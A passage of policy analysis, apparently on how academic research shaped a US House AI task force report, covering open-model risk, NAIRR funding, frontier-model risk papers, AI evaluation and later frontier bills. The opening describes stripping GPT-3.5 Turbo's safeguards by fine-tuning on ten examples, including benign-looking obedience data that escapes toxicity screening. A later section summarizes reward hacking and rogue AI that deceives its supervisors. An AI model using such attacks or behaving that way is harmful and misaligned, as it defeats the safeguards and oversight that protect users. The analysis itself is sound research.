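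Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples made it follow nearly any harmful instruction and cost less than 20 cents. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make such models safe. A second attack used ten examples that contained nothing overtly harmful but trained the model to put obedience first, so a company that screened its customers' data for toxic content could have missed it. Training on ordinary data also weakened the safeguards, even when the user had no bad intent, though less severely.

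The researchers also removed the safeguards of a closed model, through a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to the public. On a marginal-risk analysis, this narrows the difference between open and closed models, so the finding is a weaker argument for keeping weights closed than its place in a chapter about open models suggests. NTIA accepted that people could fine-tune away the safeguards of closed models, but argued that a difference remained, because a company can inspect the data that customers upload and mix safety examples into the training, while nobody can impose such measures on a person who has a copy of the weights.

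The evidence for academic influence is weaker here than for safe harbors. Several groups published similar results within a few months, and NTIA cites two others, one of which removed the safety training from a larger version of Llama-2 for less than $200. The task force could have learned that safeguards are fragile from any of them, though the point still came from researchers who had run the experiments.

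### Objections to marginal risk

Some of the best arguments against the idea appear in the work of people who use it. One concerns the baseline. If each new model is compared with the models already available, every release may seem to add little risk, even if the total increase is large. Suppose a government acts only when a release raises a risk by more than 5 percent. Ten releases that each raise it by 4 percent would all pass, and together they would raise it by 48 percent.

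NTIA's third condition is vulnerable to this problem because it counts only the danger that future models add to that of models already released. The agency defends this by arguing that a restriction can only prevent what has not yet happened. It also warned against using one unsafe model as an excuse for releasing another. A better safeguard would be to compare new models both with existing ones, to see what a restriction would achieve, and with those available at a fixed date, to see how much the danger has grown. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different baselines, so the objection applies more to careless use of their framework than to the framework itself.

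Timing is a harder problem because researchers usually measure what a model can do after its release, and release of the weights is irreversible. If regulators wait for evidence of harm, it may therefore come too late for restrictions to work. NTIA proposed watching closed models, which tended to reach new abilities first. Commenters told the agency that open models followed about six months to a year and a half later, and officials could use that interval to test the danger and respond. This works only if the interval is long enough and the government is ready to use it. NTIA admitted in 2024 that the government could not yet monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks.

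Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework covers known kinds of misuse and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. They set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative and did not offer a way to weigh risks against benefits. For these reasons, they wrote that the framework was not a complete guide to release decisions. A low marginal risk for known misuses is good evidence against a restriction aimed at those misuses, but it can't establish by itself that there is no reason for any restriction, which is roughly how the task force's sentence reads.

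Finally, an open model's marginal risk can be low because the alternatives are dangerous too. If a closed model and an open model both help a criminal, the open one adds little risk, but the harm is still large. Supporters can fairly reply that this is a reason to regulate both, since restricting only open models would leave the problem in place. That reply is sound if someone then deals with the closed models, but it doesn't justify leaving both alone.

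### CBRN threats and cyberattacks

The task force treated CBRN threats as a special case by recommending that systems be evaluated on their capabilities. That makes sense, because a dangerous ability matters whether the model is open or closed. But evaluating capabilities is less thorough than a full marginal-risk analysis. A model might answer difficult questions about viruses and still add little danger if attackers lack the laboratory skill to use the answers.

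In 2024 the evidence about existing models was mostly reassuring. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which access to language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. NTIA likewise judged that no current model gave more help with such weapons than public sources did, and noted that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and expertise. But it expected that future models might be different, especially those trained on specialized data or better at multi-step reasoning. It also worried about AI tools for designing biological molecules, which can produce new information instead of repeating what is already public. Some of these tools were far smaller than the models the executive order had directed it to study, so a rule based on size could miss tools that a test of capabilities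 would cover.

The task force was more confident about cyberattacks, describing advanced attacks with open models as "largely speculative". This was defensible in December 2024, although the evidence was already mixed. NTIA had found the marginal risk unclear and thought that hackers might not bother to replace tools that worked. It had also reported that Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details, and cited early experiments in which closed models broke into websites without human help. The agency expected phishing and similar deception to be the most significant near-term use of open weights, and warned that open models might lead to more attacks than law enforcement could handle.

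Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had looked at the same question in January 2024. In a passage that NTIA quotes, it expected that finding and exploiting software flaws would still rely on human experts in the near term, so AI would mainly help attackers who were already capable. It saw a realistic possibility that such limits would matter less as better models spread.

The phrase "largely speculative" fits the near-term part of the British forecast better than the rest, which allowed that the limits might weaken. The phrase also covers only advanced attacks, while NTIA was concerned about phishing and the number of attacks too.

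Even clear evidence of attacks with open models would not by itself justify restricting them. Restrictions in the United States would do little about weights published in other countries, a limitation NTIA pointed out in 2024. To measure the marginal risk, investigators would have to find out how many of the attackers who used open models would otherwise have used closed models or older tools, or given up.

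## Research funding: what universities wanted and what the report recommended

The central problem in the task force's chapter on research, development and standards is that even the richest universities cannot train a model that matches the most advanced ones, although anyone can study or adapt an open model. The task force backed federal support for fundamental research and shared computing, as universities had hoped, but did not say how much funding either should get. It asked Congress only to "examine" the NAIRR, a program that provides shared computing power, data and tools, although a House committee had already voted to make it permanent.

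### The shortage of computing

The task force wrote that universities could not keep up with the leading companies and that researchers were leaving for industry. These problems make each other worse. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, so researchers who need such models have a reason to join a company that owns the chips. Professors who leave also stop taking on doctoral students, so fewer new researchers are trained.

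The task force justified public research funding partly with an old argument about basic science. In a passage that AAU quotes, the members wrote that the government pays for research "in areas where the industry lacks incentives to invest", including public health and weather prediction. A company will rarely pay for a discovery that its competitors can use for free, so less of this research would be done without public funding. The task force recommended that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy's Office of Science keep making research grants.

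Shared computing needs a different justification, and Obernolte gave one at a committee meeting in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him as saying that, as AI research needs more computing, it "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". That secrecy would prevent other scientists from checking the work or building on it.

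Even a generously funded NAIRR would solve only part of the problem the task force described. It could provide chips for experiments, but it wouldn't raise professors' salaries to match what companies pay. If hundreds of groups shared its computing power, none would get enough to train a frontier model. It would mostly help with work that needs more computing than a university department has but much less than a leading AI company uses, such as testing existing models or training small ones.

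### How the NAIRR began

The idea had academic backing well before the task force existed. *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, mentions a recommendation from the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary federal advisory body. It also credits Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI with work that "significantly advanced the concept", but doesn't explain what Stanford contributed. Heinrich had pushed for the group that designed the resource, so this is an insider's account.

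Congress ordered the design work in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of the annual defense policy law. The design group, also called a task force, published its plan in January 2023 and estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. In July 2023, members of both parties and both chambers introduced the CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence) to create the resource. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*, the bill put the National Science Foundation in charge, through a program management office.

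President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a pilot, so the foundation could start one without waiting for the bill. It launched the pilot in January 2024, planned to run it for two years, and put $30 million into it in fiscal 2024. That was roughly 7 percent of the estimated annual cost of the full resource, which averaged about $433 million in the 2023 plan. A pilot would be expected to cost less than the full program, but researchers were still far from getting the system they wanted.

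The House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act and eight other AI bills on 11 September 2024 (Axios, 2024). A Senate committee approved its own version of the act during the same Congress, according to Heinrich's office. Neither version became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

### What universities asked for and what they got

The most direct request came in November 2024, when universities and technology companies urged Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act. A month later, the task force stressed the importance of the NAIRR pilot but asked Congress to "examine" the NAIRR, which is much less than asking it to pass the bill.

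Don Beyer, a Democratic member of the task force, wrote in a statement published by the Augusta Free Press that the report recommended codifying the NAIRR, which means writing it into law. The report itself only recommended studying the NAIRR. Beyer knew the subject well and became a lead sponsor of the bill three months later. The statement may reflect an earlier draft, since Foster recalled that drafts had singled out individual bills, or it may just be a generous reading.

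Obernolte's wish for unanimous approval probably explains the cautious wording better than a lack of information does. It gave anyone who objected to a new federal program a chance to soften the language. The task force probably knew about the bill, since the House Science Committee had approved it three months earlier and Anna Eshoo, one of the bill's two lead House sponsors, sat on the task force.

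The Computing Research Association (CRA) objected that the task force had set no spending target for university research, whereas the Senate's AI working group had recommended at least $32 billion a year in May 2024. CRA described the proposed money as funding for non-defense AI research. The Association of American Universities described it as funding for "innovation", a broader term, so universities could never have expected to receive all of it. The senators had also urged Congress to provide the rest of the science funding authorized by the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act.

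| Document | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR design plan, January 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | A full NAIRR |
| National Science Foundation, fiscal 2024 | $30 million | The NAIRR pilot |
| Senate working group, May 2024 | At least $32 billion a year | All non-defense AI innovation |
| Senate spending bill, fiscal 2025 | $30 million | The NAIRR |
| House task force, December 2024 | None | Fundamental research and shared computing |

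The Senate working group's proposal of $32 billion a year did not commit anyone to spending the money. Heinrich, who helped lead the group, also put $30 million for the NAIRR into a Senate spending bill for fiscal 2025. That is less than a thousandth of the proposed sum, although the proposal covered far more than the NAIRR. The figure still gave universities a target to measure each budget against. The task force's recommendation has no such target, so Congress could halve its grants for AI research and still claim to be supporting that research.

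The task force also pressed universities to commercialize more of their work through technology transfer, which means licensing inventions to companies or starting new companies to sell them. AAU presented the recommendation as an offer to make commercialization easier, and universities do earn money from licenses. But the recommendation is in tension with the main argument for public funding, which is that the government should pay for research that companies won't. If that argument is right, the value of the research can't depend mainly on whether companies want to buy the results. Commercialization may also draw more researchers out of universities, which was one of the problems the chapter set out to address.

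Of the chapter's main recommendations, this one looks the least like something academic computer scientists would have asked for. It fits better with the members' interest in economic growth and the task force's assignment to keep the United States ahead in AI. Universities got more of what they wanted on training. The task force described a "significant gap" in AI talent, supported the National Science Foundation's work on AI curricula, and recommended better science and engineering education.

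### Influence without a panel

Appendix II lists no panel on research funding, but universities may not have needed one, because some task force members already knew their case and had put parts of it into legislation. Eshoo was sponsoring the CREATE AI Act, and Obernolte supported it. Valerie Foushee, another member, had a bill with Frank Lucas, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, to spread AI research beyond the country's top 100 research universities. Lucas presented both bills to the committee in September 2024, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*.

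Academics usually make this case to congressional committees. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, told a House Science Committee hearing, "We simply cannot compete against China" without the NAIRR. According to NYU Tandon's *NAIRR 'Essential' to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*, the pilot had by then awarded more than 150 resource grants. Obernolte, who chaired the subcommittee, had reintroduced the CREATE AI Act after it failed in the previous Congress. The testimony came too late to affect the task force's report, but it shows why this sort of influence is hard to trace, since Stoyanovich made the same argument about China that politicians make. Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, used it to support the Senate bill.

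Stanford's boot camp for congressional aides in August 2024 was another opportunity to argue for the NAIRR. It may have made Johnson's and Jeffries' aides more sympathetic, but the report made no firm recommendation on it.

The reasoning in the research chapter matches what academics had argued for years. By 2024, however, the idea of a shared resource had also appeared in a federal law, a detailed government plan, a working pilot and a bipartisan bill. Staff could have taken the reasoning from any of these, including the House Science Committee's own work. Universities deserve some credit for the idea, so they probably influenced the chapter indirectly. The record doesn't show that the task force's own consultations added anything, and the report's recommendation was weaker than the bill the universities wanted.

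### The CREATE AI Act becomes cheaper

Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the bill in March 2025 with one important change that would let the NAIRR accept donations from companies and federal agencies. The sponsors presented this as a way to avoid a large new federal expense, according to the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). The association also warned that the bill faced new difficulties under the Trump administration. MeriTalk connected the donations to the administration's campaign to cut federal spending.

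Four senators introduced their own version on 29 April 2026. Congress usually authorizes a program in one law, often with a maximum amount, and provides the money in a separate spending law. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would authorize the NAIRR without naming an amount. The National Science Foundation would have a year to set up the NAIRR, which would connect researchers and teachers with computing, data, software and training materials from federal agencies, states and private organizations.

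Universities would be among the main users, along with nonprofits, government agencies and small businesses that have received federal funding. The program office could charge them fees and spend the income without a further vote by Congress. It would have to offer some free access, but could base the amount on cost, demand and "available funds". When funds were short, it could therefore legally offer university researchers very little free computing.

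Relying on donations also weakens one of the main reasons for a NAIRR. Cory Booker, a Democratic sponsor from New Jersey, said it would keep AI research from being "shaped only by a small number of large companies". Yet large technology companies are among the most likely donors of computing power, and donors can choose what to give and when to stop. Researchers who need a company's chips might hesitate to publish unfavorable findings about it, unless the program office keeps donors out of decisions about who gets access.

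Supporters can reply that donated computing is better than none and that Congress could add money later. A permanent program required by law would also be harder for a future director to close than the pilot. The pilot did continue after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, as a foundation spokesman told FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* in 2025. These are good reasons to pass the bill, but the bill isn't a substitute for the $2.6 billion plan.

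The published lists of supporters contain more industry groups than universities. Heinrich's office named Indiana University, the Business Software Alliance, the Information Technology Industry Council and three other organizations. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists that council, the AI policy group SeedAI, and IEEE-USA, which represents engineers. Such lists are often incomplete, and dozens of universities had backed the earlier bill in 2024. Still, the lists suggest that the sponsors thought industry support would win more votes than academic support.

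The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) listed 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors for the bill and, at the beginning of September, showed no further action. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, noted in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* that the foundation had been running the pilot for two years. The pilot had therefore reached its planned end without a permanent program to replace it.

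The committee did specify amounts for other purposes. At the same meeting, it approved $20 million a year for the federal center that evaluates AI models. The center had received up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it after the committee's chairman promised to work on the figure.

Proposals to help less prominent institutions did worse. In 2024 the committee considered an AI education bill that would have created centers of AI excellence at community colleges and technical schools. When it took up a new version in June 2026, it voted down a Democrat's amendment to allow up to eight such centers, according to the House Science Committee. It also rejected Foushee's proposal to write into law the National Science Foundation's ExpandAI program, which supports AI research and teaching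 at minority-serving institutions. The education bill itself passed unanimously. Members of both parties therefore agreed on shared computing and AI training in general, but not on setting aside support for the colleges that had the least of either.

### What Congress did with the report

On the day the report came out, NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* described quick action as unlikely. Obernolte did not yet know whether the task force would continue, and House Republican leaders did not renew it. *The Hill Republican who could get a deal on AI*, a February 2026 news article reposted by a politics blog, described the recommendations as "virtually unheeded". A senior Republican aide told its reporters that the report was "somewhat outdated" because of a new administration and a different mood in Congress. A Democratic aide who had worked closely with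 the task force thought Republican leaders had sidelined Obernolte, but his spokesman disputed this.

Lieu and Obernolte's American Leadership in AI Act, which came two months later, was the most direct attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. It combined many bills that other members had already introduced. According to Lieu's office, the act would widen access to shared research resources, support cooperation between universities, companies and government, and hold competitions for ambitious research. It would also fund AI education and study the technology's effects on jobs. The office's summary gives no budget for the research provisions.

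The package weakens the description "virtually unheeded", since the task force's two leaders had turned many of its recommendations into legislative text. But introducing a bill is easy, and members had written many of the component bills for their own reasons. It is hard to credit the report for the CREATE AI Act, for example, because the bill is older than the task force, had passed a House committee before the report came out, and might well have returned in 2025 without the report.

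In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a much more controversial draft that would make the NAIRR permanent, set rules for frontier models, and override many state AI laws for three years. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the draft would let the NAIRR accept cash, services and property from private donors. The draft would also have the White House science office list the federal datasets that agencies should release first for training AI models, which could help researchers who lack the money to assemble their own.

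A House Democratic commission on AI, whose co-chairs included Lieu and Foushee, declined to support the draft. Both had served on the task force and favored public support for AI research. Combining the NAIRR with limits on state law could help it by putting it in a bill the technology industry badly wants, but could also delay it while Congress argues about the states. The separate CREATE AI Act avoids that risk, but it needs time on the House floor, which the majority's leaders control. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat on the Science Committee, hoped the House would vote on the committee's ten AI bills before the current Congress ends, according to her office. Any that have not become law by early January 2027 will expire.

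## Frontier-model risk: what the task force heard and wrote

Appendix II lists seven people for the task force's meetings with AI chief executives and experts. The only professor among them was Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who is also president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. But the task force wrote little about a possible AI catastrophe. Its research chapter mentions "theoretical safety concerns", cites two papers on them and then discusses testing AI systems. Academics had more effect on the discussion of testing than on anything the task force wrote about catastrophe.

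### The meetings with chief executives

The seven also included OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. Their public positions differed widely.

In March 2023, Tegmark's institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also called for dedicated AI regulators, audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research. In May 2024, Tegmark told The Guardian that large technology companies were distracting the world from the danger of extinction, and compared this to the tobacco industry's success in delaying rules on smoking.

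Andreessen had written in 2023 that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that it was a category error to fear that AI would decide to kill people. In July 2024, he and his business partner Ben Horowitz called bad government policy the main threat to technology startups. Clark's company, Anthropic, was somewhere in between. It sold frontier models, but in 2024 it asked for outside testing and urged governments to act on AI risk within 18 months. Altman had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models.

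Obernolte had told Fox News he was inclined to hold sessions behind closed doors at first, and there appears to be no public account of what any of the seven told the task force. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Tegmark talked about extinction, or whether he and Andreessen ever had to answer each other in front of the members.

Helen Toner of CSET, who was also on the list, had served on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. In September 2024, while the task force was at work, Toner told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should require developers of high-stakes AI to be more open, protect employees who report problems, support outside audits, and clarify who is liable for harm.

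### Two papers on "theoretical safety concerns"

The task force cites the two risk papers together, as if they made the same point, but they differ a great deal.

The older paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harmful behavior that results from poor design. It traces accidents to three sources. The designer may give the system the wrong goal. Even with the right goal, the designer may be unable to check the system's behavior often enough, or the system may behave badly because of how it learns. The paper derives five research problems from these sources and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

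- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room and nobody told it that vases matter.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera.
- **Oversight.** The robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep lost phones, and people can't spare the time to check every object.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should experiment with ways to mop, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
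- **Changed surroundings.** Habits that the robot learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues chose problems that other researchers could begin experiments on immediately, so "theoretical" is a poor description of their paper. They wrote it partly to get away from talk of superintelligent machines, which they thought could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". Some of the problems had already occurred by 2024. In 2016, for example, an OpenAI program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points and never finished the race.

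The other paper is much more alarming. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sort the dangers into four groups. The first is malicious use, such as terrorism with biological weapons. The second is an AI race, in which armies or companies that fear losing to a rival use unsafe systems, even though all of them would be better off if none did. The third is accidents inside organizations, which they compare to Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, where skilled people and official procedures did not prevent disaster. The last is rogue AI, systems that people can no longer control. They describe how a system might pursue a flawed goal to an extreme, drift toward new goals, seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, or deceive the people who supervise it.

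"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" admits that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to all of these risks, but argues for acting early because it might be too late by the time it is. A reader can doubt this reasoning, and much of the paper relies on invented scenarios, so "theoretical" fits it better than it fits the paper about the cleaning robot. But the task force did not weigh the reasoning or tell its readers what the four groups of risks are. The word "catastrophic" appears in the notes to the passage, as part of the paper's title.

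Neither work is purely academic. Four of the six people who wrote the 2016 paper worked at Google or OpenAI, and the other two were at Stanford and Berkeley. Two of the six, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later founded Anthropic with Clark and others. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

The task force probably found the two papers through a third that it also cites, *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), by Burden, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Burden's first sentence refers to growing concern about AI risks, "both existential and socio-technical", and cites six references, starting with Hendrycks and colleagues and then Amodei and colleagues. The task force's sentence about safety concerns closely resembles Burden's and cites the same two papers. Both papers are famous, so a staff member could have known them already, but the resemblance suggests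 that someone drafted the passage with Burden's introduction at hand. This would also explain why the task force says so little about catastrophe before turning to tests, since Burden spends only a sentence on the risks before moving to the main subject.

### Why the tests lack rigor

The task force wrote that current ways of evaluating AI lack rigor, relying on Burden and on Narayanan and Kapoor (2023). Narayanan and Kapoor, both Princeton computer scientists, had given a talk on the problem. Sayash Kapoor was also first author on the marginal-risk paper.

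Burden's main complaint is that most tests report how well a system did on a particular set of questions, which reveals little about what the system can do elsewhere. The usual score is an average:

average score = (sum of the results on all test items) / (number of items)

Suppose that a system solves every small maze and no large one. It scores 80 percent on a test with 80 small mazes and 20 large ones, but 20 percent if those numbers are reversed. Burden would prefer a report on the largest maze the system can reliably solve, because that result does not depend on the mix of mazes in the test. It also lets people predict how the system will do on a new maze before they use it.

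One example from real tests is sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is favorable or unfavorable. HELM, a large set of tests from Stanford that Burden considers among the best of its kind, tested it only with English film reviews. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge the tone of, say, a complaint to a hospital. Burden adds that a system could do well on the original collection of reviews without understanding them, by identifying each film and looking up its average rating online. HELM's designers had partly dealt with this by adding reviews with small edits that reverse the verdict.

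General-purpose models make the problem worse because people can ask them for almost anything and combine tasks in ways that no tester expected. The number of test items needed for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary. If each feature has ten possible settings, two features give 100 combinations and six give a million. No company can try every combination, so testers have to find out which features cause failures.

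One of the three difficulties Narayanan and Kapoor named in testing models is that results depend on the wording of the question. After reports that GPT-4 was getting worse, they found no evidence that it had lost any ability, only that it needed slightly different prompts. Another difficulty is that an exam may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. A law graduate who passes the bar exam probably has skills that carry over to legal work, but they thought a pass was almost no evidence that a model had such skills.

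The third difficulty is contamination, where test questions appear in the model's training data. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that GPT-4 solved all the coding problems it was given from before 5 September 2021 and none from after that date. The obvious explanation is that it had memorized the older answers. Anyone who tested it only on older problems would have thought it an excellent programmer. The researchers could not tell whether the same had happened with the legal and medical exams that GPT-4 passed.

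This is the clearest academic contribution to the task force's treatment of AI safety. The report cites the three researchers by name for a technical argument they had made in detail, and the chapter supports more research and standards for testing AI. None of them is among the professors in Appendix II, so staff probably found the argument in their own reading. The task force could also have learned from others, including Anthropic, that testing needed work, but a company would have had less reason to explain why its models' exam results meant so little.

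The task force got part of the argument wrong. It presented current tests as bad at comparing AI systems, but these researchers thought comparison was what the tests did best. Burden wrote that a system scoring 80 percent is probably better than one scoring 50 percent, though a test can't separate two systems that both score 99 percent. Burden mainly criticized the tests for what they fail to show about a single system. In AI as Normal Technology's *Evaluating LLMs is a minefield*, a short introduction to their slides, Narayanan and Kapoor called the problems they described "somewhat distinct" from those of developers choosing between models. They recommended tools such as HELM for making that choice.

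More importantly, the task force used Burden's criticism without Burden's reason for making it. Burden works partly at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and calls the state of AI evaluation "dangerously flawed". The danger is that a weak test can convince people that a system is unbiased or does not deceive its users, when the test would have missed the fault. A company might then put the system in charge of something on which lives depend. The task force treated unreliable testing mostly as an obstacle to trustworthy products, while Burden also sees it as a reason to worry more about the most capable systems.

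Burden also objected to the tests for "dangerous capabilities" that AI companies and safety groups were developing. The skill that lets a model write malicious software also lets it defend a network, and most people are capable of harm that they never do. Burden wanted testers to study the circumstances and incentives that lead a system to behave dangerously. On CBRN threats, the task force advised judging systems by what they can do. Burden's objection applies to that advice too, but less strongly, because a person who wants a weapon already intends harm and needs only the capability from the model.

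The problem persisted into 2026. Princeton University's notice of Sayash Kapoor's doctoral defense that July, *Sayash Kapoor will present his FPO "The Missing Science of AI Evaluation"* (2026), describes an "evaluation crisis" in which lab performance does not predict real-world usefulness.

### What counts as a frontier model

The task force cites *Regulating the AI Frontier*, by Toner and Fist, in Appendix VI, where it discusses the definition of frontier AI. They wrote the article after workshops in the summer of 2023 with people from universities, companies and civil society. Staff from OpenAI and Microsoft were technical contributors. Timothy Fist was then at the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank. Both he and Toner later spoke to the task force.

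Toner and Fist explain that "frontier" can refer to models at or beyond the current limit of what AI can do, so the category changes as the technology improves. It can also refer to any model above some level of risk, so old models remain in the category forever. GPT-4 was a frontier model in the first sense in 2023 but not by 2026. It would still be one in the second sense if it had ever been dangerous enough. Toner and Fist considered the first meaning more practical for regulators because governments understand the newest models least.

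A law also needs a way to decide which models are covered. The easiest measure is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is simple to define and check, tends to rise with ability, and exempts small developers if the threshold is high. But new methods may produce the same ability with less compute, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to the U.S. rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into small ones. A compute threshold can also miss narrow systems, such as future versions of the protein-folding model AlphaFold, that could be dangerous without being large. Toner and Fist suggest combining compute with other criteria, such as test results, and letting a regulator update the list.

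Toner and Fist both spoke to the task force, and its report cites their article. This makes the article the strongest case in the report's treatment of frontier models on the first two steps of the test for influence. But it is weak evidence of academic influence, because the report uses it only to show that definition is difficult, Toner is only a borderline academic, and Fist worked at a think tank.

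The national security chapter has a few remarks on advanced capabilities. Appendix II omits the names for the national security sessions, so nobody can connect these remarks to a particular researcher. The chapter's recommendations are about the government's own use of AI, including training at the Defense Department, policy on autonomous weapons, and international cooperation on military AI.

### Proposals that the task force left out

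By 2024, researchers had published several detailed plans for regulating frontier models. The best known was *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. They focused on models with abilities that could severely threaten public safety, such as designing new biochemical weapons or evading human control. They did not expect companies to regulate themselves adequately, and they called for safety standards that officials and outside experts would keep up to date, government access to information about what companies were developing, and a way to enforce the standards. One enforcement option was to require a license to release a frontier model, and possibly to develop one.

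The group included Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor then at the University of Toronto. Fist was another co-author. But several others worked for AI companies, so calling licensing the universities' proposal would be wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to make developers legally liable for damage their systems cause, restrict access to the most dangerous models, require audits, and put general-purpose AI under public control. With liability, a regulator doesn't need to know in advance which precautions work, because the company has to find them or pay for the damage. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, since no company could pay for a pandemic, and a company that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to care how much worse the damage gets.

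The task force did not recommend licensing, liability, or mandatory testing before release. It could have found plenty of academic support for its decision on licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor called proposals for licenses to build AI "dubious" in a talk that the report cites on testing, and had argued elsewhere that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective. Toner and Fist thought licensing would be difficult to carry out because agencies lacked expertise and developers had no settled safety practices that a license could require. They also warned that powerful companies might shape the rules to suit themselves. The researchers whose work the task force used were therefore more skeptical of licensing than Altman had been in 2023.

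There was also a reasonable technical argument against mandatory testing, which was that no agreed set of tests worth requiring existed. The evidence that current tests lack rigor is a good reason to wait. But Toner and Fist had suggested a way to make progress in the meantime. Developers would first have to report the tests they already ran, and regulators would later make the useful ones mandatory. The government would build its own expertise and support independent auditors, so that companies would not keep "grading their own homework".

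The most surprising omission is a registry of frontier models, which Toner and Fist considered ready to put into practice. A company would have to register a large model before anyone could legally use, buy or sell it. It would give the regulator four kinds of information:

1. how much computing the training required;
2. the main facts about the training data and the model's design;
3. its test results, including any tests for dangerous abilities;
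4. the company's measures for managing risk and for keeping the model secure.

The regulator would decide what to publish, because some details could expose trade secrets or help hackers. The proposal was modest in that it would not have stopped anyone from releasing a model, and it fitted the task force's wish to legislate in steps as understanding improved. It also came from an article that the report cites, written by two people who spoke to the members.

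The members may have thought that the government already had enough information. President Biden's executive order also required developers to report on models trained with more computing power than any before. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the rule as a welcome but only first step, because putting up an apartment building involved more public oversight than building a frontier model. A president can withdraw an executive order without Congress, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025, about a month after the task force published its report. A registry created by law would have been harder to remove.

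Disagreement among members is another likely explanation. A few members who saw a registry as the beginning of a licensing system could have kept it out of the report.

### The frontier bills of December 2026

Two years later, members of Congress were proposing much of what the task force had left out. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

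| Idea | Earlier supporters | Similar measure in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission before release | Anderljung and colleagues, as an option | Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for advanced models |
| Government role in testing | Anderljung and colleagues; Toner and Fist, in stages | All three proposals set up evaluations |
| Liability for developers | Hendrycks and colleagues; the 2023 open letter | The SAFE AI Act would cover a model's unintended actions against third parties |
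| A slower pace of development | The 2023 open letter | The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Lori Trahan, who had worked with Obernolte on the June 2026 draft. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is closer to the task force's cautious approach than the other two. But even this bill would let officials block a model, a power the task force did not recommend.

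The change came after models had improved enormously and Congress had watched the companies' voluntary promises for two more years, so it does not mean that academics won an argument they had lost in 2024. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation accuses each of the three leading developers of having abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments, with no outside standard to prevent it. This is an advocacy group's judgment, but it matches what Anderljung and colleagues predicted about self-regulation in 2023.

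The bills also did not need the level of agreement that the task force required of itself, since a senator can introduce a bill alone. The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest in several respects, was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A similar recommendation from the task force in 2024 would have needed the agreement of twelve Republican members and Speaker Johnson.

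## The proof demanded of catastrophic risks and of near-term harms

The task force told Congress to act on demonstrable harms rather than speculative ones. It applied this standard to faked images and voices as well as to open models, so catastrophic risks were not the only ones that had to meet it. But it applied the standard unevenly. It was willing to treat a model's abilities as evidence of a CBRN threat before anyone had been harmed, yet it made mostly mild recommendations on discrimination, even though victims had been documented for years.

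### Where the rule appears

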